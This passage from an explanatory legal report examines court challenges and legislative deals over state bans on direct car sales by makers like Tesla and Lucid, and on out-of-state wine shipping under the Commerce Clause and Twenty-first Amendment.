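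In *St. Joseph Abbey v. Castille* (2013), the Fifth Circuit sided with Benedictine monks in Louisiana who had been selling plain wooden caskets they made. The state's funeral board, nearly all of whose members came from the trade, had ordered them to stop. The court held that protecting a favoured industry is not a legitimate purpose on its own, though a state may still favour an industry if a judge can find some other rational reason for the law. The judges found none in this case. Louisiana had no rules about how to build a casket, and its residents could order one from another state without a funeral director's help.

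Tesla and Lucid lost this argument even in the Fifth Circuit, one of the better courts in the country for it. The disagreement between the circuits matters only when a law's sole remaining purpose is to protect an industry from competition. A state that can offer any other reason wins in the Sixth Circuit as well as the Tenth. For car sales, the Fifth Circuit had already accepted another reason, which was to limit vertical integration. The monks were also vertically integrated on a small scale, since they made the caskets they sold. But Louisiana's casket law shut out every unlicensed seller, including shops that made nothing, so limiting vertical integration would not have explained it.

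The second doubting judge in Lucid's case said Smith's approval of the vertical-integration rationale "sits uneasily" with the monks' case. If the Supreme Court took up a direct-sales ban, it would have to decide whether a judge may accept a purpose like "preventing vertical integration" without asking what harm it prevents. It might never address whether naked protection is allowed.

### Commerce Clause claims and state law

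Ford also argued, unsuccessfully, that the Texas ban violated the dormant Commerce Clause. Judge Edith Jones agreed with the outcome but called the ban "about as negative toward interstate commerce as legislative action can get" and hoped the Supreme Court would give more guidance. Lau thinks the Court did so in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The justices upheld a California law on the humane production of pork, but by Lau's count a majority were willing to weigh a state law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits. Under that balancing test, from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court can strike down a law if the burden clearly exceeds the benefits.

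The test would suit carmakers better than rational-basis review because a judge would consider a ban's actual benefits, not just conceivable ones. A challenge under it would still be unlikely to succeed. Texas's ban applies to carmakers wherever they are based, including Tesla, which has its headquarters in Austin, so it is hard to argue that the ban discriminates against out-of-state companies. Lucid's appeal did not raise the Commerce Clause.

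Carmakers have done better in cases about what a state statute means. In 2014 the highest court in Massachusetts threw out a suit by dealers against Tesla because it read the state's ban as protecting dealers only from their own manufacturer. An Illinois court let Rivian and Lucid sell directly. But legislators can undo such a victory by amending the statute. Tesla says that before a 2017 amendment, Louisiana's law also barred direct sales only by manufacturers that competed with their own dealers. The dealers' association admits that it lobbied for the amendment but says the change only clarified the law.

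Georgia's state constitution expressly lets legislators regulate new car sales to prevent fraud, unfair competition and other abuses. When Georgia refused Lucid a dealer's licence, Lucid sued in the state's own courts. On 17 February 2026 the Georgia Supreme Court left the ban in place. It held that the clause protects a law only if legislators passed it for one of the listed purposes, as the law firm Lathrop GPM's *Georgia Supreme Court Upholds Direct Sales Ban Under State Dealer Law* (2026) explains. This test is stricter than the Fifth Circuit's because a purpose that lawyers proposed afterwards would not count.

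The Georgia court also let one of Lucid's claims proceed. A 2015 amendment widened Georgia's ban and added an exception. According to JD Supra's *Georgia Supreme Court Examines Constitutional Limits of Direct Sales Ban*, Lucid may argue that the whole amendment is "special legislation", meaning a law that singles out particular parties when it should apply generally. The trial court must now consider that argument.

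### A regulator made up of competitors

Tesla's Louisiana suit went further on a different claim, about the people who enforce the law. The Louisiana Motor Vehicle Commission licenses everyone who sells or leases new vehicles in the state. Fifteen of its eighteen commissioners handle licensing and discipline, and all fifteen must hold licences from the commission. Nine of them belonged to the Louisiana Automobile Dealers Association and had ties to dealerships that competed with Tesla.

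Tesla could not sell cars in Louisiana, but it could lease them and do warranty repairs on its own fleet. It announced a New Orleans service centre in 2018. Dealers complained by email to the commission's executive director, Lessie House, who replied with assurances such as "I am on it." In 2020 a state legislator asked the attorney general whether Tesla's activities were legal. The attorney general consulted the commission, which largely sided with Tesla but also raised a concern about its members' antitrust liability. The attorney general sided with the dealers.

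Five days before the attorney general's opinion came out, the commission opened an investigation and subpoenaed Tesla's leasing company. A later subpoena demanded records of warranty work on any vehicle in the state. Tesla objected that state law gave the commission no power over a company that repairs its own fleet. In a vote that included Tesla's competitors, the commissioners decided to make Tesla comply but let it wait while it went to state court.

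Tesla argued that this violated procedural due process, which guarantees a fair hearing before an unbiased decision-maker. The main precedent was *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), in which an Alabama board of independent optometrists had tried to take away the licences of optometrists who worked for companies. The Supreme Court held that people with a substantial financial interest in a case should not decide it. But in *Friedman v. Rogers* (1979) it held that nobody has a right to a sympathetic board, so a business can't sue merely because its rivals hold the seats and has to wait until the board acts against it.

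Smith thought the subpoenas were enough. In his view, Tesla did not have to show that any commissioner was actually biased, because the commissioners' financial interest in keeping out a rival way of selling cars created the risk of bias. Even a lawful investigation would not remove that risk. If Tesla did have to show actual bias, Smith thought the emails were enough at this stage, when a judge has to assume the plaintiff's allegations are true.

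Judge Dana Douglas dissented. The Fifth Circuit had upheld a dealer-majority commission in Texas in 1985, reasoning that dealers who judge warranty complaints might favour other dealers or might be glad to blame a competitor. Douglas saw Louisiana's commission the same way. It had never charged Tesla with breaking the ban on direct sales, and it had opposed the dealers' association on leasing. A subpoena is an ordinary way to find out whether a company is staying within an exemption. Douglas wrote that if this was unconstitutional, federal courts would be inviting challenges to all sorts of state boards, since people from the regulated trade commonly sit on them.

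Smith was more persuasive on the 1985 case. A dealer deciding whether a car is a lemon may have mixed motives, but a dealer deciding whether Tesla may operate in the state has a fairly clear motive to keep it out. Douglas was more persuasive on the evidence, since the commission's record did not suggest that it was trying to drive Tesla out. Tesla attributed that record to the commissioners' fear of an antitrust suit.

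The ruling is also weaker than it looks. Judge Catharina Haynes, the third member of the panel, agreed that the claim should go ahead but neither joined Smith's reasoning nor gave her own. Tesla's *Brief in Opposition* (2025), which urged the Supreme Court to leave the ruling alone, stressed that Smith had written only for himself and disputed that his opinion was necessarily binding precedent. The claim also could not have won Tesla the right to sell cars in Louisiana, because the ban came from the legislature and even a fairer commission would have had to enforce it.

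### Antitrust and state-action immunity

Tesla's antitrust claim also did not challenge the 2017 amendment. Antitrust law generally doesn't reach a state's own legislation or a trade association's lobbying for it. Tesla instead accused the dealers and commissioners of agreeing to use the commission's powers to push Tesla out of leasing and repairs. The trial court dismissed the claim, finding the private defendants immune and the alleged agreement with the commissioners implausible. Smith sent the claim back for reconsideration, without deciding its merits, because Tesla's alleged injury came from an investigation he had just found unlawful.

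If the case had continued, the commissioners might have invoked state-action immunity. The Supreme Court set out the test for it in *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980). California required wine producers and wholesalers to file their prices with the state, and a wholesaler who sold for less could be fined or lose its licence. Midcal, a wholesaler that had sold 27 cases of Gallo wine below the filed price, argued that the scheme was price-fixing.

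The *Midcal* test requires a clearly expressed state policy and active state supervision. California's statute clearly expressed a policy of fixing wine prices, but the state failed the supervision requirement because no official set the prices or checked whether they were reasonable. The state only enforced the prices that private companies chose.

It was long unclear whether a state agency needed supervision too, until the Supreme Court decided *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015). Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists, and the board sent dozens of letters telling non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. North Carolina's statute did not mention teeth whitening. The Court held that a board controlled by active participants in the market it regulates gets immunity only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor can't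 be a participant in the market, and must have the power to veto or change a decision and actually review its substance, not just be able to.

Nine of Louisiana's fifteen commissioners would count as control, so they would probably have needed to show that the state supervised them, which looks difficult. The attorney general gave an opinion on what the law meant but did not review the decision to investigate Tesla. A state judge was reviewing the subpoena only because Tesla had gone to court.

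Some car regulators don't have this weakness. In *New Motor Vehicle Board v. Orrin W. Fox Co.* (1978), the Supreme Court considered California's version of the rule that lets a dealer protest against a new rival nearby. A protest alone put the manufacturer's plan on hold until the state board had held a hearing. General Motors and two dealers argued that this gave private businesses the power to block their competitors. The Court disagreed, because the legislature had deliberately replaced free competition with regulation, and the state board had the final say rather than the protesting dealer. The case shows that a state can let a dealer's protest delay a competitor for months without breaking antitrust law, provided that the state makes the decisions itself.

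Even if immunity did not apply, Tesla would have had to prove an agreement. Douglas thought Tesla's own allegations suggested there was none, since the commission had repeatedly refused the dealers' requests. She also noted that Tesla's customers were suing it in California under antitrust law over its control of repairs.

### The settlement in Louisiana

The commissioners asked the Supreme Court to throw out the due process ruling and have the Fifth Circuit reconsider the case. Tesla had not asked the Court to review the equal protection ruling, so the question of whether a state may ban direct sales was not before the Court when it denied the commissioners' petition in June 2025. By then the commission had refused licences that Tesla needed to lease cars from its New Orleans site. Louisiana changed its law while the petition was pending, but Tesla told the justices that the change neither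 ended the investigation nor reversed the refusal, according to MLex's *Tesla says change in Louisiana law doesn't resolve US antitrust claims* (2025).

On 21 July 2025 Tesla settled with all the defendants and moved to dismiss the case (Stempel, *Tesla settles lawsuit challenging Louisiana direct sales ban*, Reuters, 2025). The state officials maintained that they had only been doing their jobs. Reuters did not report the terms, and the settlement ended the case before the trial court could rule on bias, supervision or the alleged agreement. Gregory Lala, who chaired the Louisiana Motor Vehicle Commission during the litigation, was still chairman in January 2026, when he announced that a task force wanted to merge the commission with the state's regulator of used-car dealers (*LMVC Minutes*, 2026).

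## Alcohol shipping and the rule against favouring in-state sellers

Carmakers have had little help from the dormant Commerce Clause, because a ban on factory-owned showrooms covers a carmaker in Austin as much as one in California. Wine sellers have done better, because several states have let local businesses ship wine to customers' homes while forbidding out-of-state businesses to do so, and judges are supposed to scrutinize such differences. But wineries have won far more than wine shops, largely because judges disagree about how much of the three-tier system the Constitution protects.

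### When a burden on outsiders is lawful

During the petrol shortage of 1973, Maryland's governor ordered a survey of filling stations, which showed that oil companies had favoured the stations they ran themselves over independent ones. The legislature then barred oil producers and refiners from running stations in the state. Maryland had no producers or refiners of its own, so every company that had to give up its stations came from elsewhere. Exxon ran 36 of the affected stations. The oil companies' lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that refiners ran 197 of about 3,800 stations in Maryland.

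In *Exxon v. Maryland* (1978), the companies argued that the law created "a protected enclave" for local dealers. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld it. The law could not favour local refiners, because Maryland had none. It also gave Maryland dealers no advantage over dealers from other states, since it did not restrict several national chains that owned stations in Maryland but did not refine oil. On this reasoning, a law discriminates when it treats businesses of the same kind differently because of where they come from. Maryland's law instead distinguished refiners from all other businesses, although every refiner was from out of state.

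Justice Harry Blackmun dissented on this point. He found that in practice the law protected dealers who were nearly all local and excluded refiners who were all from out of state. If his view had prevailed, most states that ban direct car sales would have had to defend the ban with evidence, because their dealers are local and most carmakers are based elsewhere.

The companies also had evidence that the law would hurt buyers. Three of them sold only through their own stations, at lower prices than the big brands' dealers, and said they might leave Maryland. The justices accepted that buyers might lose out but thought this bore on whether the law was wise, not whether it was constitutional. The Commerce Clause, they wrote, "protects the interstate market, not particular interstate firms", and other refiners would supply the petrol.

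The companies' last argument was that petrol is a national market, so no state should regulate how companies sell it. Other legislatures had passed or were considering similar laws, which together could disrupt a national business. The Court called this a significant concern, but noted that the companies feared every state would adopt the same rule, not that states would adopt conflicting ones. It said it had only rarely read the Commerce Clause as barring states from regulating a whole field, and then only where a lack of uniformity would impede the flow of goods.

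### How a bottle reaches a buyer

States set up three-tier systems after Prohibition ended in 1933, partly to stop brewers and distillers from owning bars and pushing people to drink. Ohio's written rules are fairly typical. The state's liquor division issues separate permits to makers, wholesalers and shops, and a company generally may not hold permits in more than one tier. Ohio collects an excise tax from the wholesaler, sets minimum prices, and limits the number of shops in each district based on the district's population. The state keeps prices high to discourage drinking.

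Each tier also adds its own markup. Suppose a winery sells a bottle to a wholesaler for $15, the wholesaler adds 30%, and the shop adds 50% to what it paid. The buyer pays $29.25. If the winery could ship the bottle itself, it could charge $25 with delivery included, spend $3 on the carrier and keep $22. The winery and the buyer would both be better off, but the wholesaler and the shop would lose a sale.

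A small winery may be unable to sell through a wholesaler. In *Granholm v. Heald* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the number of American wineries had more than tripled in thirty years, to over 3,000, while the number of licensed wholesalers had fallen from 1,600 in 1984 to 600 in 2002. Many wineries made too little wine for wholesalers to find it worth carrying. Domaine Alfred, a Californian winery that made 3,000 cases a year, could not fill requests from customers in Michigan. Even if it had found a Michigan wholesaler, the markup would have made the sale uneconomic.

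### The wineries' case

Michigan let its own wineries bypass the three tiers and ship straight to customers with a licence, while a winery from any other state had to find a wholesaler and a shop. New York's rule looked fairer because it let outside wineries ship to New Yorkers, but they first had to open a branch office and a warehouse in the state. Juanita Swedenburg, who ran a small winery in Virginia, mostly wanted to send bottles to tourists who had visited and gone home, and a New York warehouse would have cost far more than those sales were worth.

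In *Granholm*, five justices held that both states discriminated. Under the ordinary rule, the states had to show that no reasonable, even-handed law would serve their purposes. They cited two main purposes, keeping wine from minors and collecting tax.

The U.S. Supreme Court noted that about 26 states already allowed some direct shipping of wine and reported no problem with minors buying it online. A state that was still worried could require an adult's signature on delivery. The tax argument didn't apply to Michigan, which did not rely on wholesalers to collect the tax on out-of-state wine. New York could require out-of-state wineries to get a permit before shipping, as it did with its own. Federal law also gave wineries incentives to obey state law.

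The ruling did not require any state to allow shipping. The New York Times reported that the Court required equal treatment but left states free to choose their response, and a state could comply by stopping its own wineries from shipping. Most states chose to allow shipping instead, and by 2026 nearly every state let wineries ship to homes in some form.

### What the Twenty-first Amendment adds

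This would have been simple for an ordinary product, but alcohol has its own clause in the Constitution. Section 2 of the Twenty-first Amendment prohibits anyone from bringing alcohol into a state "in violation of the laws thereof". Read literally, this seems to cover any import rule a state makes, including one that favours local wineries. Michigan, for example, had a law against shipments from outside the state, so shipping alcohol there would violate state law.

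Justice Clarence Thomas read it that way in dissent, and wrote that the majority "turns the amendment's text on its head". The majority relied on history. Before Prohibition, Congress had let states regulate out-of-state liquor, but only on the same terms as their own (a later section covers these statutes). The majority concluded that the amendment restored those powers without adding a power to discriminate. The amendment's plain words supported the dissent, as did some of the earliest cases, which the majority set aside because they had ignored this history. The majority gave the better account of what states could do before 1919, and more recent cases supported its reading.

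*Granholm* was about wineries, so it was still possible to argue that states could favour local shops and wholesalers. Tennessee gave liquor-store licences only to people who had lived in the state for two years. When outsiders applied, the trade association of Tennessee's existing liquor stores defended the rule up to the Supreme Court. In *Tennessee Wine & Spirits Retailers Association v. Thomas* (2019), seven justices rejected that argument and struck down the residency rule.

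They also set out the test that the Sixth Circuit later applied to Ohio. The test considers a law's purpose and predominant effect, and it is easier for states to meet than the ordinary rule. But a state still can't ignore alternatives that treat in-state and out-of-state sellers alike, because their existence suggests that the discrimination serves some other purpose.

Tennessee had almost no concrete evidence that requiring applicants to have lived in the state for two years made anyone safer. The requirement did not teach people to check identity cards. The state could vet applicants wherever they lived, and it could inspect the stores because they were in Tennessee.

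The justices did say that the amendment allows the three-tier model, in which a state separates makers, wholesalers and shops, but that a judge must assess each further feature on its own merits. They said the two-year rule was not essential to the model because many states with three tiers had no such rule. States have since argued that other rules of theirs are essential.

### Three shipping rules for one state

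The cases are easier to follow with one state and three possible laws. Suppose a state has 200 wine shops, and its legislators must decide who may send wine to people's homes. They consider three drafts:

- No shop may ship wine to a customer.
- Any licensed shop in the country may ship, provided that it gets a permit, pays the state's tax, has the carrier check the buyer's age, and sends no household more than 24 cases a year.
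- Only shops with premises in the state may ship.

The complete ban would almost certainly survive because it treats a shop in the state capital the same as a shop in Chicago. The permit law would also survive, since everyone has to meet the same conditions. A Chicago shop could still argue that the ban burdens interstate commerce too heavily for the good it does, but that is a different and harder claim, which a later section discusses.

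The local-only law treats the two shops differently, so the state has to justify it. Under *Tennessee Wine*, a judge would ask what problem arises when a Chicago shop ships but not when a local shop does, and why the conditions in the permit law would not address it. A state might be able to answer with inspection records and tax data. That would be harder if the state also let wineries across the country ship to its residents, because out-of-state wine would already be arriving by carrier from sellers with no local premises.

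Customers might prefer the local-only law, which gives them 200 shops to order from, to the complete ban, which gives them none. But the complete ban is much safer in court, because the rule against discrimination protects sellers from unequal treatment and does not guarantee buyers any particular amount of choice.

### Shops in other states

Many states have laws similar to the local-only law. In 2022 a dissenting judge in a North Carolina case counted eleven states that let out-of-state shops ship wine to their residents, a small fraction of the number that let wineries do so. Economics probably explains part of the gap. Local shops may not stock a small winery's bottles, whereas a shop in another state sells much the same wine as a local shop, bought from a different wholesaler.

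Consumers and out-of-state retailers have sued over these rules in many states, often with the same lawyers. The table shows the outcomes of the main cases.

| Case | State | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lebamoff v. Whitmer* (2020) | Michigan | State won | Two of three judges found the state's health evidence sufficient |
| *Sarasota Wine Market v. Schmitt* (2021) | Missouri | State won | Local premises are essential to the three tiers |
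| *B-21 Wines v. Bauer* (2022) | North Carolina | State won, with one dissent | The rule discriminates but is essential to the three tiers |
| *Anvar v. Dwyer* (2023) | Rhode Island | Back to the trial judge | The three tiers do not by nature require local premises |
| *Chicago Wine v. Braun* (2025) | Indiana | State won | One judge saw no discrimination, another saw enough evidence |
| *Day v. Henry* (2025) | Arizona | State won, with one dissent | Local premises are essential to the three tiers |
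| *Block v. Canepa* (2026) | Ohio | State lost | The evidence did not support the rule |

In the Indiana case, Judge Frank Easterbrook thought the rule was even-handed. Indiana bars all shops, local or not, from sending wine by common carriers such as UPS. Shops with premises in Indiana may deliver using their own employees, but a company from anywhere can open a shop there. His reasoning resembles that in *Exxon*, where outside dealers could still own stations. It fits less well with *Granholm*, because New York also let outside wineries ship once they had opened premises in the state, and the justices counted that as discrimination. In the Arizona case, Judge Danielle Forrest similarly objected that it "defies both precedent and common sense" to say Arizona avoids discrimination by making outside shops open a store there.

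The majority in the Arizona case originally found that the rule did not discriminate. In September 2025 it replaced that opinion with one that left the question open and upheld the rule as essential to Arizona's three-tier system, because wine from a shop in another state would never pass through an Arizona wholesaler and Arizona's inspectors could not visit the shop. The judges mentioned thousands of inspections. But Libation Law Blog explains that once they had called the rule essential, they thought they did not need to ask whether protecting health was its predominant effect or whether an even-handed rule would work as well.

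*Tennessee Wine* requires judges to ask those two questions, so much depends on the word "essential". The states have a fair argument that the word applies. Tennessee's residency rule had nothing to do with how a bottle travelled, whereas an out-of-state shop that ships to Arizona bypasses Arizona's wholesalers. If enough people bought that way, the three-tier system would mainly cover people who shop in person.

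The Sixth Circuit had a better argument in the Ohio case. It reasoned that banning outside shops from shipping cannot be essential to a three-tier system, because eleven states keep three tiers and still let outside shops ship. The Supreme Court had used the same reasoning about residency requirements. The Sixth Circuit also found that Ohio had largely given up on the three tiers for wine, so its restrictions "cannot be essential features of a system that does not exist for wine". A California winery may ship to Ohio households and sell unlimited amounts directly to Ohio shops, without a wholesaler. Warehouses outside Ohio may ship wineries' orders. Until 2021 some outside shops could get shipping permits as brand owners or importers, and those that did may still ship.

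Ohio also argued that a court could do nothing useful for House of Glunz, the Illinois shop that brought the case, because state law requires shops to buy their wine from permit holders in Ohio. If that requirement applied to House of Glunz, the shop would have to buy wine in Ohio, take it to Illinois and send it back, which would make no business sense. The judges answered that the requirement covers only holders of an Ohio shop permit, which House of Glunz cannot get, and that a court might be able to suspend the requirement if it prevented a remedy.

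Judge Michael Scudder's opinion in the Indiana case avoids the dispute about what is essential. He agreed that Indiana's rule discriminated, but he reviewed the state's evidence on enforcement and found it sufficient. Libation Law Blog's *The Sky Did Not Fall* (2026) calls this opinion the blueprint that states should study. It advises both sides to focus on the evidentiary record, which is sensible when they can't predict which judges will hear their case.

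### Ohio's evidence on inspections, tax and minors

Ohio had more than four years to gather evidence, and its case shows how strong the usual arguments are when judges examine them closely.

Ohio's main argument concerned inspections. Between September 2021 and January 2024, its agents carried out several thousand inspections of permit holders and issued 935 notices and 46 citations. In 2021 someone fell ill after drinking a wine called Saint Sadler. Agents traced it from the shop to a man in Cleveland who was making it in unsanitary conditions, and they seized hundreds of bottles. Ohio correctly said that its agents could not have removed the wine from a shop in another state.

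The judges were unimpressed, because Ohio's only example involving wine was Saint Sadler, who had no licence and was using a home winemaking kit. His case is weak evidence about professional shops. Ohio could not name any case of harm from wine that a licensed shop had shipped across a state line. It also already let wineries in other states ship wine to Ohio, on conditions that it could easily set for shops as well. These wineries must keep a record of each shipment, send the invoices to the tax commissioner, report their customers' names and addresses every year, and tell customers about any recall.

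Ohio's wholesalers, who had joined the case, replied that wineries need a federal permit and shops do not. That is true, and it might have helped their argument if Ohio had required a federal permit of every out-of-state shipper. But Ohio also allows out-of-state warehouses and brand owners to ship, and they have no federal oversight either.

The argument about numbers was also better than the judges' treatment of it suggests. America has about 5,000 wineries but between 400,000 and 640,000 wine retailers, by Ohio's figures. No state could monitor all of them, but in practice few would apply for permits. In states that allow out-of-state shipping, the total number of out-of-state permit holders, including wineries, ranges from under 50 to about 2,000. Ohio could also limit how many permits it issued. A shop willing to ship without a permit is a harder problem, but it could ignore a ban just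 as easily.

Ohio said that collecting tax from wholesalers kept wine expensive and paid for some of the harm that drinking causes. Its expert conceded that the state's wine tax was low and could name only three states with a lower one. Ohio already collects tax from the wineries that ship wine there.

The judges found the argument about minors the weakest. Ohio lets its own shops take orders online and ship any kind of alcohol, which is no less risky for teenagers than shipping from out-of-state shops. Ohio also requires whoever delivers wine from out-of-state wineries to check the buyer's ID, and it never explained why the same check would fail for out-of-state shops.

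The plaintiffs also challenged a rule that barred an Ohioan from carrying more than six bottles of wine into the state in any thirty days, while allowing them to transport up to 288 bottles bought from an Ohio seller. The state offered almost no separate defence of this rule. The judges pointed out that an Ohioan could order 288 bottles a year from a Californian winery but could not visit it and drive home with seven.

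This makes it hard to explain why the same appeals court upheld a similar Michigan rule in 2020. Two of the judges in that case had also noticed that letting outside wineries ship weakened the health argument, but they decided that Michigan's evidence was barely enough and that the other side had not refuted it. Michigan's wholesalers say the two states' laws and the evidence in the two cases differ, which is partly true because Ohio had made unusually large exceptions for wine. But the later judges also seem to have asked for stronger evidence. Because the test depends on a law's "predominant effect", two panels can require different strengths of evidence without openly disagreeing.

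### Prices and choice

If shipping makes wine cheaper, that supports both the buyer's case and the state's. Ohio argued that outside shops would undercut its minimum prices and so encourage drinking, and it showed that House of Glunz had sold some wines for less than comparable Ohio shops did. The judges found this argument speculative, because Ohio's expert had no data and could say only that shipping might "potentially" lower prices. The plaintiffs answered that people in some states that allow shipping by outside shops drink more than people in Ohio, while in others they drink less. The judges were also cautious about this comparison, because people who already like wine might be the ones who get the law changed.

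A 2003 Federal Trade Commission staff report on barriers to selling wine online, which the Supreme Court later drew on in *Granholm*, offered better evidence on prices than Ohio's expert did. It found that spending on direct shipments had doubled between 1994 and 1999, to $500 million a year, or about 3% of all wine sales. It called state shipping bans "the single largest regulatory barrier to expanded e-commerce in wine".

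The commission's staff also compared online prices with those in shops around McLean, Virginia, a suburb of Washington, at a time when Virginia banned shipments from outside the state. In a sample of popular wines, 15% of those on sale online were not in any wine shop within ten miles. Buyers who chose the cheapest delivery could save an average of 8 to 13% on bottles costing more than $20, and 20 to 21% on bottles costing more than $40, though cheap wine could cost more online.

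Delivery costs explain the pattern. If a website charges 20% less than a shop but adds $3 a bottle for delivery, someone buying a $40 bottle saves $8 on the price and comes out $5 ahead. On a $12 bottle, the buyer saves only $2.40 and ends up paying 60 cents more than in the shop. Most people buying an ordinary bottle for dinner would gain nothing from ordering it, so the savings went mainly to people buying expensive bottles.

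The study probably underestimates how many wines local shops lack. Shops are most likely to stock popular wines, so a sample of less famous ones would presumably have included more that were unavailable locally. The results also may not carry over to places with cheaper wine or fewer shops, because McLean is a wealthy suburb.

Virginia opened its market in 2003. Alan Wiseman and Jerry Ellig, who had worked on the original comparison, then looked at prices around McLean again and found that the gap between local shops and online sellers had narrowed. This suggests that local shops responded to the new competition, which would mean that people who never ordered a bottle online benefited too. Price comparisons from two dates in one local market can't rule out other causes, but they are more direct evidence than anything available on direct car sales. The estimates for car sales rest on projected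 savings, and nobody has compared prices before and after a state lifted its ban.

### The Supreme Court's refusals

By the spring of 2026 the losing sides in the Arizona and Indiana cases had asked the Supreme Court to hear their appeals. On 6 May the Sixth Circuit ruled against Ohio, and the next day the Arizona consumers cited that ruling to the justices as proof that appeals courts were now in open conflict. On 18 May the Court turned down both petitions without explanation. Such a refusal means only that fewer than four justices voted to hear the case, and does not endorse the decision below.

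Ohio could have asked the full Sixth Circuit to reconsider, which might have settled the conflict between its Michigan and Ohio rulings, but the state went straight to the Supreme Court. The consumer and the wine shop that had won said the ruling was right but still wanted the justices to take the case, because a win there would apply nationwide. Michigan's beer and wine wholesalers, who might have been expected to support Ohio, urged the justices not to take it, because they had a favourable ruling of their own to protect. The Court refused Ohio's petition in October.

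The two sides disagree about how divided the courts are. Alcohol Law Review, which is sympathetic to the states, lists victories for them in nine federal appeals courts, including the Sixth Circuit for its Michigan ruling and the First Circuit, although the First Circuit's 2023 decision on Rhode Island was sceptical of the state's position. The plaintiffs in the Ohio case count a four-to-three split on whether states may require local premises. The states' supporters seem to be counting who won, while the plaintiffs seem to be grouping courts by their reasoning. By either count, a wine shop that wants to ship to another state will usually lose in court.

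Another ruling is pending in the Seventh Circuit, which on 17 September 2026 heard two wine collectors' challenge to Illinois's ban on deliveries by out-of-state shops. Easterbrook was on the panel, according to Alcohol Law Review's *Archives for 2026* (2026). The judges seemed unsure and questioned the state's reasons for the ban, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Questions Illinois' Out-Of-State Liquor Delivery Ban*. House of Glunz, the shop that won the right to equal treatment in Ohio, is based in Illinois, so the ban has been protecting it from competition by Ohio shops.

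The practical effect of that right depends on the remedy the trial judge in Ohio chooses, which must stay as close as possible to what the legislature wanted. For the limit on bottles that people carry home, the Sixth Circuit suggested removing the six-bottle cap. It gave no such guidance on shipping, because several statutes combine to create the shipping ban, so House of Glunz may still be unable to ship to Ohio.

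## How Tesla and other entrants won exemptions from state legislatures

Wine sellers had reason to bargain with legislators, who can replace a rule that judges strike down. Carmakers that wanted to sell directly had even more reason, because they have mostly lost in federal court. In about half of the states where Tesla could sell its cars by 2025, it relied on a clause that legislators had added since 2013. Most of these bargains followed a similar course. Dealers sued over Tesla's licence or pressed officials to refuse it, and Tesla complained in public. Legislators who didn't want to close Tesla's shops or open the market then wrote an exemption narrow enough for dealers to accept.

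### From a refused licence to an exemption

New Jersey had given Tesla two dealer licences by 2013, although its law stops carmakers that grant franchises from selling to the public. Under pressure from dealers, officials delayed renewing the licences, and in March 2014 the state's Motor Vehicle Commission banned direct sales. Tesla turned its shops into galleries, where staff could show a car but not discuss its price, and sent buyers to its website or to shops in Philadelphia and Manhattan. Governor Chris Christie said he was only enforcing the law and that Tesla needed a new one. In 2015 legislators passed a law that lets a carmaker sell from up to four locations if it makes only electric cars and held a New Jersey licence by the start of 2014, conditions that only Tesla met.

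Tesla did not need a new law in Massachusetts. State law barred manufacturers from owning or operating dealerships, and in 2012 the dealers' association sued Tesla over a gallery that did not sell cars. In 2014 the state's highest court held that the dealers lacked standing, the right to bring a case, because legislators had aimed the law mainly at manufacturers that mistreat their own dealers, and no one in the association was a Tesla dealer. The ruling took away the dealers' means of enforcing the ban without giving Tesla an exemption. Lau reads it as opening the state to any manufacturer without franchised dealers, unless legislators change the law.

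Dealers also lost on standing in Missouri. A trial judge ruled in 2016 that the state should not have licensed Tesla, but an appeals court reversed him a year later because only an applicant who had lost or failed to get a licence could challenge a licensing decision. Dealers who could not sue needed legislation, as Tesla did in other states.

In 2013, as Tesla prepared to open its first shop in Ohio, the state's dealers had a ban on direct sales added to a bill that required drivers to move over for maintenance vehicles. Legislators dropped the amendment, and in March 2014 Tesla and the dealers agreed that Tesla could have three shops and other manufacturers none. That same week, New York's governor brokered a deal that let Tesla keep the five shops it already had there.

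Caps on the number of shops became common in these deals. The table lists the caps in Lau's survey that legislators wrote into statutes.

| State | Year | Most shops | Makers that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 2014 | 5 | Electric makers with a licence before 26 March 2014 |
| Ohio | 2014 | 3 | Electric makers with a licence by 1 January 2014 |
| Pennsylvania | 2014 | 5 | Electric makers that had already sold there for a year |
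| Georgia | 2015 | 5 | Tesla |
| New Jersey | 2015 | 4 | Electric makers with a licence by 1 January 2014 |
| Maryland | 2015 | 4 | Any electric maker without dealers in the state |
| North Carolina | 2019 | 6 | Electric makers with a licence by 1 March 2019 |
| Mississippi | 2023 | 1 | Electric makers with a licence since 1 August 2021 |

A cap on the number of shops doesn't limit sales, because one shop can sell any number of cars. Georgia tried capping cars instead. In 2014 Tesla agreed to sell fewer than 150 there, and within months dealers told the state that it had sold 173 and should lose its licence. Georgia's 2015 law let Tesla sell any number of cars from five shops. In New York, where Tesla could not open a sixth shop, it opened galleries and later agreed with the Oneida Indian Nation to sell cars on tribal land. It has also used tribal land in New Mexico and Connecticut, where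 legislators have not given it an exemption.

A promise of jobs can help, but not reliably. Nevada's dealers accepted an exemption for Tesla in 2014 after it announced a $5 billion factory there. Tesla also built a factory in Texas, but it still has to send the cars it makes there out of the state before Texans can buy them. Rivian, another electric carmaker, chose Georgia for a $5 billion plant. The state put together $1.5 billion in incentives, but legislators did not let Rivian sell its cars directly to Georgians. Similar bills have failed in South Carolina and New Mexico, and in 2019 Wisconsin's governor vetoed one that had passed. Tesla has usually won its exemption where dealers decided they could tolerate it. Where dealers held out, as in Texas, bills have died in session after session.

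### Settlements in Michigan and Illinois

Michigan's legislators barred Tesla from selling cars in the state in 2014, and established carmakers seem to have wanted this as much as the dealers did. One legislator told Tesla's representatives, "The local manufacturers do not want you here." In 2016, after failing to get a dealer licence, Tesla opened a gallery with a single car in a Detroit department store, sent interested shoppers to Cleveland, and sued the state. The 2020 settlement left the ban in place but lets Tesla service and deliver cars in Michigan, provided that legal title changes hands in another state. A Michigan buyer can therefore look at a Tesla, collect it and have it repaired without leaving the state, so the ban probably means little more than extra paperwork for Tesla. The settlement does not cover Rivian or Lucid, which were not parties to it.

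In Illinois, dealers challenged Tesla's licence in 2019 and settled for an order allowing it thirteen shops. Two years later the state licensed Rivian and Lucid, and the dealers sued again. Rivian argued that Tesla's settlement proved other makers could sell directly too. The judge found no sign that legislators had meant to keep manufacturers out of retailing and ruled for the state, so it's hard to tell how much the settlement helped Rivian's case. The dealers appealed.

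### Exemptions that only one company can use

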